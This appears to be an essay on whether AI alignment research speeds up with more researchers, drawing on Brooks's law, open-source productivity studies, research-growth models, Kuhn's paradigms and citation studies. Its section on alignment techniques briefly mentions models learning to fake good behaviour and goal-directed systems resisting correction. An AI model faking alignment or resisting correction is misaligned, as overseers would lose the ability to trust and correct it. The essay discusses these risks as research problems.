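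Sharing results can also backfire. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) reviews computer models in which simulated scientists repeatedly choose between methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist uses whichever method looks best so far and sees the results of the scientists it is connected to. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody tries it again. Communities with fewer connections settle on the better method more often, but take longer.

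Wu and O'Connor give stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954, an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, so they blamed acid. The bacterial explanation was accepted only after Warren and Marshall's work in 1983. In one experiment, groups of six people worked on problems in which they could build on earlier inventions. The groups in which everybody saw every invention failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected groups were much more likely to reach them. But Wu and O'Connor also cite a study in which poorly connected groups were worse at solving problems.

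These findings cast doubt on the most hopeful row in the table of ten teams. Sharing cuts 14 years to three only if the first team to announce a finished step has actually finished it. If the announced result is subtly wrong, all ten teams will build on it, and working separately would have been safer. Alignment researchers' failure to build on one another's work may therefore have a benefit. In some of the models, stubborn scientists help the community by sticking with an unpopular theory long enough for its merits to show, and alignment's leaders seem quite stubborn about their own directions.

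Several replies to Soares recommended trying many approaches first and concentrating on fewer later. The theory of multi-armed bandit problems gives similar advice, which is to mostly use the option that looks best and try others occasionally, less often as time goes on. One commenter added that later researchers gain even from failed attempts, because they can read about the dead ends and choose a more direct approach. If so, the work of leaders who never collaborate still adds up a little. But if exploration takes 15 years and the chosen approach needs another ten, a field with a 20-year deadline has to choose before it knows enough.

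### How independent are today's alignment bets?

Research agendas can differ in their people, methods and vocabulary and still fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They studied techniques used together as layers of protection, where disaster requires every layer to fail at once, but the same arithmetic applies to research agendas pursued in parallel. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single layer.

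Three of the seven techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from a second AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that these share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if AI abilities grow too far or too suddenly, if models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Six of the seven techniques depend on models continuing to behave well in new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expected it to be less capable than ordinary AI for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it.

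Some combinations looked better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and it has almost none of debate's other weaknesses. Together they would cover nearly everything on the list, if they are compatible. These assessments are the judgement of two authors who call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together.

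*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field's research agendas, offers similar evidence. One agenda, steering, adjusts a model's internal workings while it runs. Another, inoculation prompting, asks for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more broadly. The review gives both an identical long list of assumptions, including that language models might scale up to AGI, that progress will be fairly smooth and that deceiving people without practice is hard for an AI. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and may just have reused a standard list, but they evidently thought it fitted both. The agendas also cluster by problem. By the survey's count, 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction.

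Researchers share expectations as well as methods. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a larger, modified version of the language models of the time, and only a handful thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. If every approach relies on the same assumption, the chance that any of them succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true, so sharing it does little harm if it is very likely to be true. Using AI for more of the research won't necessarily add variety, since AI agents working in parallel often converge on the same ideas.

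The value of one more approach depends heavily on whether it shares an assumption with the others. Ten approaches that each have a 10% chance of success, and that all need the same assumption with a 50% chance of being true, together have a 45% chance of producing a success. An eleventh approach that needs the assumption adds about one percentage point. An approach with the same 10% chance that doesn't need it adds five and a half, and even one with a 2% chance adds slightly more than the eleventh would. On funding, Dung and Mai similarly say that research should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even over techniques that are less likely to fail.

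## Why does adding people to one project yield less and less?

Soares guessed that helpers and good administration make a research leader about twice as fast. He gave no data, but software managers have argued about much the same question for half a century. Fred Brooks managed development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew the lesson programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

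### Brooks's law

Brooks objected to measuring the size of a job in man-months, the software equivalent of researcher-years. The cost of a job is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but progress is proportional to it only when workers can split the job and never need to talk to one another, as when they pick cotton. Programming differs from cotton picking in several ways.

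Experienced people have to teach newcomers the technology, the goals and the plan, and this work grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication can grow much faster. If every person's part has to fit with every other person's, a team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who must coordinate, so a team of two has one pair and a team of four has six. Finally, some tasks can't be divided. Brooks's example is debugging, which tends to be sequential. He set aside half of a schedule for testing and only a sixth for writing code, so if extra people can't speed up testing, they can at best halve the schedule.

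He illustrated the law with a job of 12 person-months, which three people expect to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, and the manager adds two people to meet the deadline. One of the original three spends the third month training them.

The original three would have needed three more months, for a total of five. With the newcomers in training, two people work on the project during the third month, which leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five. They finish after about 4.4 months in total, so the training alone doesn't make the project later. Brooks gets his result by also counting the work of dividing the job again. The team throws away some finished work when it splits three parts into five, and then has more pieces to test together. Brooks doesn't estimate these losses, but they would have to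 reach three person-months, a quarter of the original job, to cancel out the time the newcomers save.

### The size at which output peaks

Communication alone can make a team's total output fall as it adds people. Suppose each person loses 2% of their output for every colleague. A team of n people then produces as much as n × (1 − 0.02(n − 1)) people working alone.

| Team size | Pairs | Output per person | Team output |
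|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 people's worth |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2% | 1.0 |

Suppose each new member slows every other member by 2% of full speed. Output then peaks at 25 members, who do the work of 13 people at full speed. A 26th would add half a person's work, but the other 25 would together lose the same amount. The 2% is invented, and the peak depends on it. At 1%, the best size would be about 50 people, who would do the work of about 25.

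Managers avoid this problem by organizing work so that most pairs never have to talk. Fifty people in ten teams of five, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 145 pairs to maintain instead of 1,225. On OS/360, Brooks did the opposite and gave every programmer a workbook that described the whole project and grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best if they know how to use their colleagues' parts of the program but can't see inside them. Brooks at first dismissed this as a "recipe for disaster", but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he conceded that Parnas was right. The method still requires someone to specify what each part must do for the others, and in research often nobody knows this yet.

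### What Brooks did not claim

Brooks introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". It concerns people who join a late project, and has little bearing on a project that has a large staff from the start. According to *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he still thought 20 years later that it was the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning the crudest useful estimate. By then he had also accepted a newer finding that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always delay it.

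Brooks also didn't think that small teams could do everything. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. *The Mythical Man-Month* compares this with an imaginary team of ten. Brooks generously assumed that each of the ten was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that having so few people to coordinate made them seven times as productive again. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the system might have been obsolete. The large team was wasteful but finished sooner, so someone facing a deadline might reasonably make the same choice.

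Brooks's preferred compromise came from Harlan Mills, who suggested organising programmers like a surgical team. One person designs and writes the program, and everyone else supports that person. This resembles Soares's picture of a research leader with helpers, and it has the same limit, because the work can go no faster than the person leading it.

### Tests on open-source software

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, keep a public record of who changed what and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, used these records to study 164 projects with between five and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared how many people were active in each period with how many changes they submitted. Output grew roughly as the number of people to the power 4/3,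 so doubling the group multiplied its output by about 2.5, the opposite of what Brooks would suggest.

They offered two explanations. One is that a person's change may prompt others to correct it or build on it. The other is that a few people do most of the work in such projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The second explanation would be good news for a research field looking for rare talent. But their sample consisted of successful projects, as they acknowledged, and the effect was weaker in large groups. A simpler possibility is that in a busy week before a release, more people turn up and each of them does more, even if nobody makes anybody else more productive.

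Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016 from 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output by the amount of text changed each week. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that output per member fell roughly as team size to the power −0.86. If so, doubling a team raises its total output by only about 10%. The 295-day window pushes the result downwards, since a person who corrected one typo nine months ago counts as a full member. But when Scholtes and colleagues excluded people who had contributed only once, they still found that productivity fell.

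Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. Most projects in the 2014 sample had fewer than 50 contributors, and the extra productivity disappeared once more than 30 to 50 people were active at the same time. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this by applying each group's method to the other's projects. The method mattered more than the choice of projects. Under Sornette's method, output rose faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while under Scholtes's method it rose more slowly than team size in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample.

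Gut and Goldman traced part of the disagreement to a flaw on each side. Sornette and colleagues had discarded statistically weak results, which removed many periods in which output barely rose with team size. Scholtes and colleagues had included the first days of each project, when one or two founders often upload a large amount of code written earlier, which makes tiny teams look very productive. The two methods originally differed by 99 percentage points on the share of projects whose output grew more than proportionally with team size. Correcting both flaws and using all the projects reduced that gap to 49 points.

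*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022), the most careful of these studies, supports a milder version of Brooks's claim. It covers 201 projects, selected so that teams of every size from two to 1,711 were well represented. It uses several measures of productivity and adjusts for how many colleagues' code each person edited and how often. Doubling the team lowered the average member's output by 22 to 30%, so total output would still rise by 40 to 56%. People were also less productive in teams where they spent more of their time changing other people's code, which fits Brooks's explanation. But team size alone accounted for less than 15% of the variation in productivity, so it is a poor predictor of how productive a particular team will be.

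Even this result needs some caution. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies based on such records with four different data-extraction tools, and in one of the three the choice of tool changed the conclusion. All these studies also measured how much code people changed, not how useful the changes were. None of them tests Brooks's law as he stated it, because they compare large teams with small ones instead of examining what happens when people are added to late projects.

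### From a team to a whole field

Two researchers in different organisations may never need to talk, so a field can grow far beyond 25 people without collapsing under its own meetings. Its extra members may still add less than the earlier ones did, because they duplicate work or take up less promising questions. Economists usually describe this with an equation for the growth rate of technology:

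growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers' efforts add up. When λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, which Soares calls stacking. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this kind of model as its benchmark for AI research.

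Suppose a field would take ten years to reach some result with its present staff.

| Researchers | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 7.1 years | 5.9 years | 5 years |
| Four times | 5 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Ten times | 3.2 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |

Doubling the staff makes progress 41% faster at λ = 0.5 and 68% faster at λ = 0.75. Halving the wait takes four times the people at λ = 0.5 and about two and a half times at λ = 0.75. The value of β doesn't change these proportions, because if ideas get harder to find, the job takes longer by the same factor for a small field and a large one.

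Gote and colleagues' software figures correspond to a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.65, but they describe people working on one shared program, so they are not an estimate of λ for a field.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which compared research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. It found that the density of computer chips had kept doubling about every two years only because the number of researchers grew. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

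These figures don't show how much of the decline comes from harder ideas and how much from crowding. If λ is 1, ideas about chips became 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, then 18 times as many researchers did only about 4.2 times as much effective research, so ideas became 4.2 times harder to find and crowding accounts for the rest.

Estimates of λ face the same difficulty. When technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the equation implies that

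growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β.

We can therefore infer only the ratio of the two exponents from historical trends, not either one alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and concludes that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise combines the two effects into a single "return to R&D", and uses data on human researchers to predict what AI researchers would achieve.

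The ratio is enough to answer some questions about long-run growth, but not how much hiring would speed up progress. A ratio of one could mean that λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. Suddenly doubling the staff would make progress twice as fast in the first case but only 41% faster in the second. Measuring λ separately requires cases where the number of researchers changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Such cases are hard to find because people and money tend to go where progress already looks likely, so the values 0.5 and 0.75 are best treated as reasonable assumptions.

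### Trammell's ceiling

As long as λ is above zero, the equation implies that enough researchers can make progress at any speed. At λ = 0.75, for example, about 5.6 million researchers could finish in a day a job that takes 100 researchers ten years. This result is odd because that many people would hardly have time to introduce themselves in a day, let alone coordinate their work.

In his July 2026 essay, Trammell objects that the usual equation allows for diminishing returns but still assumes that each doubling of the staff raises the speed of progress by the same proportion, without end. He proposes capping the effective research effort at the amount that people currently know how to divide, coordinate and put back together. If a field of 1,000 researchers can use only 300 of them at once, hiring another 1,000 adds nothing until someone raises the cap.

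Adding people to a project yields less and less because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and because large groups are hard to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Faster chips shorten experiments, but two teams can still end up running the same one.

Trammell is mainly interested in what happens after AI takes over AI research, when the number of artificial researchers could grow extremely fast. He distinguishes three cases:

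- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research effort, it never gets in the way, and the usual equation gives the right answer.
- If it rises more slowly than the research effort but faster than technology itself, progress still accelerates explosively, only later and more slowly than the usual equation predicts.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

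He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and records without years of training. He thinks this could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Raising it further would require continually finding better ways to organise the work, which is also a research problem.

The argument that some ceiling exists is convincing, since no number of people can do everything at once, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. To measure that, Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem and seeing when the extra agents stop helping. Without such measurements, his model shows that forecasts based on the usual equation could overestimate the speed of progress, but not by how much.

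### Which costs apply to alignment?

Training newcomers takes time from experienced mentors, who are in short supply, and whether the field recovers that time depends on the deadline. Suppose a newcomer takes a year to become useful and uses a quarter of a mentor's time until then. The field loses three months of experienced work, and gets it back within three months if the newcomer then works as well as the mentor. In that case, hiring would slow the field down only if the deadline were less than about 15 months away. Brooks's law in its strict form is therefore a reason to worry about the endgame that Byrnes describes, when a frightened industry might hire thousands of people at once, but it is a weak argument against hiring several years ahead.

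Pairwise communication probably slows alignment research less than it slows a software project. Most alignment researchers work in small groups, and Soares complained that the leaders of these groups hardly build on one another's work. They avoid the work of coordinating, but they also miss the benefits of dividing a large problem. Coordination would take more work if a company tried to combine many methods into one working safety system, because each method would have to fit with the others.

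When many newcomers choose the same popular topic, they are likely to duplicate each other's work. Some duplication is useful, since a few independent checks of the flawed 1954 ulcer study might have saved decades. But the tenth repetition of a sound result adds very little, and λ would fall if most new researchers spent their time that way.

It is less clear whether alignment ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues studied mature industries with clear measures of success, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Alignment is a young field that may still have easy discoveries left, and it has no agreed measure of progress from which to calculate λ or β. A count of published papers would be a bad substitute, because it would rise with the number of researchers even if they were all repeating one another.

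## Does a field need a shared framework before many people can help?

Without an agreed measure of progress, researchers also struggle to know which of their colleagues' results are worth building on. Many people in alignment describe their field's condition as "pre-paradigmatic", a term derived from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

A paradigm is the set of shared problems, methods and standards of success that lets a field's researchers build on each other's work. Kuhn thought that before a field has one, any fact about its subject seems as relevant as any other, so people collect facts almost at random and each author has to start again from the foundations. One of his examples was electricity in the early 18th century, when there were nearly as many theories as leading experimenters. Once a paradigm exists, most scientists do what Kuhn called "normal science",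 which he compared to solving puzzles because they can expect each problem to have a solution and can recognise one when they find it. Eventually there are too many failures the paradigm can't explain, and scientists replace it with another in a revolution, losing some of the old results.

Large numbers of people are most useful during normal science, when a field shares a paradigm. A thousand chemists can each study a different compound and combine their results, because they agree on what a compound is and how to measure it. Without a paradigm, a thousand people may each start a separate approach. In an online discussion about alignment's lack of a paradigm, one participant said that researchers' efforts build on each other only if they point in roughly the same direction, which requires agreement on what counts as progress. Without that agreement, the work of many researchers might not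 accumulate, but they might still find a paradigm sooner than a smaller group would.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Soares's defenders sometimes describe the same transition as a path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. The phrase comes from Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, which uses causation as its example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds.

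Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Some sophisticated thinkers had called it a perfect theory of learning from experience, but it turned out to have subtle gaps. He feared that a similar gap in the theory behind a self-improving AI could be fatal.

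The philosophical stage of work on causation lasted centuries, but few people were working on the question and none had a deadline, so this history doesn't show that the stage has to be slow. The order of the stages is also less strict than the title suggests. A commenter pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright worked out the mathematics for a simple class of cases long before Pearl, because he had a practical problem to solve.

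John Wentworth makes a similar claim about alignment today. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he writes that researchers lack both the answers and the right "frames" for thinking about the problems. His post *The Plan* adds that they don't know which questions are most important. He compares the task to building a very tall tower, where most of the testing should be on metals and beams instead of on slightly taller towers. Many people can test beams at once, but only after someone has realised that beams need testing.

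Wentworth thinks alignment is especially well suited to independent researchers, because it needs people who will try new ways of thinking about it. So even on his view, a field without a paradigm can use more people, provided they don't all try the same thing.

### How does a paradigm begin?

Wentworth advises researchers in such a field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and plans to one another, which he says is how ideas spread and eventually form a paradigm. The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks this misreads Kuhn. He argues that a paradigm forms when one approach solves problems that even people with other approaches consider important, not when people with different frames talk until they agree on some average of them. Kwa therefore recommends asking researchers with other approaches which problems they most want solved, then working on those problems with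 one's own methods.

If Kwa is right, researchers agree on a framework after the first impressive results, and many groups can look for those results in parallel. Ten groups with ten frameworks can work on the same problem, and if one succeeds, the others have a reason to switch to its framework. But researchers would still have to agree on which problems are important and what would count as solving them, and alignment researchers may not. A participant in the discussion about paradigms could think of only a few cases of progress on alignment in their own view, "let alone anyone elses".

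Researchers do agree to some extent. In the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth recalls comparing views with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. They were only guessing, and Wentworth thought they would agree because there was enough money to fund even work based on views he considered probably wrong. That much agreement is enough to support many separate attempts, but not for researchers to build on one another's results.

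### Does machine learning already provide one?

Others think the field already has a paradigm, or can borrow one. In the 2025 post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey argues that interpretability has had a paradigm for some time. He sees two "waves" of research within it so far, and thinks the second has entered a crisis and a third may be about to begin. If he is right, the field is going through Kuhn's cycle quickly, without waiting for a generation of researchers to retire.

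Sceptics answer that a field can have a poor paradigm. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* refers to a thought experiment about applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which people already understand completely. Disabling parts of the chip and watching what changes doesn't reveal how it works. If interpretability researchers make the same mistake with AI systems, adding researchers will produce more facts without improving understanding of those systems.

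People also disagree about whether alignment has a big central problem at all. One commenter observed that in many fields, including machine learning, most people make small parts work slightly better. Better training data, better network designs and faster hardware mostly combine without trouble, so thousands of people can contribute separately. Someone replied that this is possible only because those fields have already solved their central problems. The first commenter answered that many people did not notice when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, solved its central problem. Alignment researchers could also have a good enough framework without knowing it.

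The two commenters disagreed about how long today's methods would keep working. The first thought that, with careful use of existing methods, the risk of handing control to AI far more capable than people might fall to perhaps 25%. The second couldn't think of any current alignment technique that would plausibly still work on such systems. If the second is right, a large field organised around current methods could make steady progress by its own standards and still have to start again later.

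Language-processing research gained the benefits of a paradigm without a deep theory. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), David Jurgens and colleagues studied how papers in the field cite one another. They found growing consensus, with researchers increasingly building on the same earlier papers and spending less effort disputing them. They attributed the change to statistical methods borrowed from electrical engineering and to shared evaluations, in which everyone tests their systems on the same tasks. They called the result "rapid discovery science", the sociologist Randall Collins's term for fields that agree on methods and move quickly to new problems.

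Alignment could adopt shared tests too, which might attract more people. One commenter on Wentworth's post knew of respected researchers in other fields who stayed away because progress in AI safety was so hard to measure. But a shared test helps only if it measures the right thing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises proposals to judge interpretability by measured results, and the discussion includes a warning that work will survive for scoring well rather than for producing understanding. Language-processing researchers could check a translation against what a person would write, but alignment researchers have no example of a safely aligned superhuman AI to check their methods against.

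### Do new ideas have to wait for a generation to die?

Soares's claim that fields advance by generations relies partly on Planck's remark about opponents dying. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a subfield when a leading scientist dies. From a list of 12,935 elite US life scientists, they selected 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used keywords and other text from papers to identify 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

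After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among the papers by non-collaborators, the number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of these non-collaborators came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

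This partly supports Planck, since the presence of a leading scientist did seem to keep new ideas out. But the stars rarely blocked anyone directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. A funder could reduce that reluctance by paying outsiders to enter the field while the star is still alive.

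The results fit a strict generational theory less well. The newcomers were mostly established scientists who changed subject, not students who had grown up with a new idea. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young, but if old scientists were standing in the way, the deaths of older stars should have had the larger effect. Total output in the subfields rose by 5%, though this estimate is statistically uncertain, and the newcomers published no more overall than before, so the deaths mainly changed the direction of research.

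The study also covers only normal science. Biomedical researchers had shared a basic picture of molecular biology for decades, and the newcomers' papers didn't overturn it. Planck was talking about revolutions. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutions more slowly than novices do. So generational change may delay a new framework, but 25 or 30 years is not a proven minimum.

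### Do large fields get stuck?

More outsiders may bring more new ideas, but other researchers still have to notice them. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that this gets harder as a field grows. Readers who face too many papers stop judging each new idea on its merits and look for links to famous work they already know. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, so none of them builds up a following. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. A grain that falls alone can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand falls quickly, many small slides interfere with one another.

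They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations among them. The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between this year's and next year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
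| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

A correlation of one would mean that the ranking didn't change at all. The second row isn't necessarily good news, because it covers only the papers that ever reached the top, and papers in larger fields were less likely to do so. Those that did got there very quickly. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that ideas in big fields no longer win support gradually, as readers discover them through other people's work.

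Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain the pattern. A young field might try many directions, settle on a good one, and then grow because it has settled. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, say they cannot directly rule this out. When they controlled for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, compared with the 0.49 difference in the table. The two figures come from different calculations, but they suggest size alone explains well under half of the pattern.

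A stable list of famous papers is also an imperfect sign of stagnation. Chu and Evans mention that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and had led the list every year since 1982, yet the field has kept advancing. That paper describes a way of measuring protein, and people keep citing a useful method whether or not theories change. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and deep learning, which both spread quickly through very large fields. According to the post, new theories are likely to spread much less easily.

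That distinction matters for alignment, where many proposed frameworks are theories that are hard to check. Alignment researchers publish far fewer than 100,000 papers a year, so within their own field they should still be able to notice a good idea. But artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects in the data. The more alignment researchers treat machine learning as their paradigm and publish within it, the more their ideas must compete for attention with other machine learning papers.

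### Should the extra people work in small teams?

A field can grow by adding small teams or by making its teams bigger. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and concluded that large teams develop existing ideas while small teams disrupt fields with new ones. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people's work in teams of different sizes. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, "largely disconnected" efforts, most of which will fail.

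The finding relies on the disruption index, which the last row of the table also uses. For any paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite it together with at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

A high D suggests that a new paper has replaced the work it built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it with its references and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. If the new paper had also listed a famous reference cited by 300 other papers, D would fall to 0.1, although the paper's contribution would be the same.

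Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this flaw produced most of the apparent advantage of small teams, because larger teams cite more references. In a sample from 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until those papers had as few references as single-author papers. D then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new index, 1D, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and distinguished prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than D did.

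Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They show that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score under 1D. A famous paper with many obscure references will therefore look disruptive regardless of what it contributed. In their example, a Nobel-winning paper extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 under D but +0.61 under 1D. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative D scores, 106 have positive 1D scores. 1D may rise with team size partly because larger teams' papers tend to receive more citations.

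The reply is convincing about 1D but doesn't fully support the original claim. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work, meaning the bottom 5% of D. That doesn't show that teams were less likely to produce highly disruptive work, since they might produce more of both. Huang and Xie say their results don't show what adding an author to a paper would do. Neither side has settled whether small teams are better at changing a field's framework.

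*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) traced 72 fields through an archive of 1.5 million papers and found that small teams of early-career researchers with interdisciplinary backgrounds tended to write the early papers, while larger, more specialised teams wrote the later ones. This may only mean that new fields have few people and little money, but together with the study of star scientists who died, it suggests that researchers who move between fields are a good source of new directions.

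Even a successful small team might not help in time. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) report in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that small teams' transformative work takes a decade or more to show up in citations, and that measuring after only five years can make large teams look more disruptive. Huang and Xie found no such reversal in older papers, even when measuring after two years. If the delay is real, a field with ten years left could already contain the right framework and not recognise it in time.

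### Which part has to happen in order?

Someone has to think of a workable framework, develop it until it solves a problem that researchers in other camps care about, and then convince those researchers. These steps must happen in order, but extra people affect each one differently. Thinking of the framework depends heavily on luck and on who tries, so having more people try independently can speed it up. Developing it is mostly serial, because a small group has to work through each difficulty before it can see the next. Convincing others can take longer in a larger field, especially if they can't check the result themselves.

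Suppose one group would need 12 years on average to find the right idea, with the same chance of success at every moment, then four years to develop it and five to convince the field, for a total of 21 years. Twelve independent groups would find the idea after one year on average, reducing the total to ten. Doubling the number of groups to 24 would save only six more months, and progress would be slower overall if the larger field took more than six months longer to accept the idea. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why growth might help a small field a great deal and later start to slow it down. By then, a test that rival camps accept in advance could save more time than another dozen groups, because it would shorten the five years of persuasion.

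## How many people and years did founding theories take?

The times in that example are invented, but historians have dated the steps behind several real frameworks. Soares cites two of them, general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, as work that took years of solitary thought. The table adds three more frameworks.

| Theory | Problem posed | Founding result | Years | People (rough estimates) | Main waits |
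|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | 1824 | 1850 (two laws), 1865 (entropy) | 26 to 41 | 1 to 3 until the 1840s, then about 10 | Experiments on heat and work; an idea |
| Quantum mechanics | 1900 | 1925 to 1927 | 25 to 27 | A few at first, 100 or more by the 1920s | Experiments; ideas |
| General relativity | 1907 | 1915 | 8 | 1 until 1912, then 2 or 3, plus about 6 helpers and rivals | Ideas; finding existing mathematics; correcting an error |
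| Information theory | 1924 | 1948 | 24 | 2 in the 1920s, perhaps 10 by the 1940s | An idea |
| Grothendieck's algebraic geometry | 1949 | 1960 (schemes), 1973 (last Weil conjecture) | 11 to 24 | About 5 in the 1950s, then perhaps 20 | New mathematical tools |

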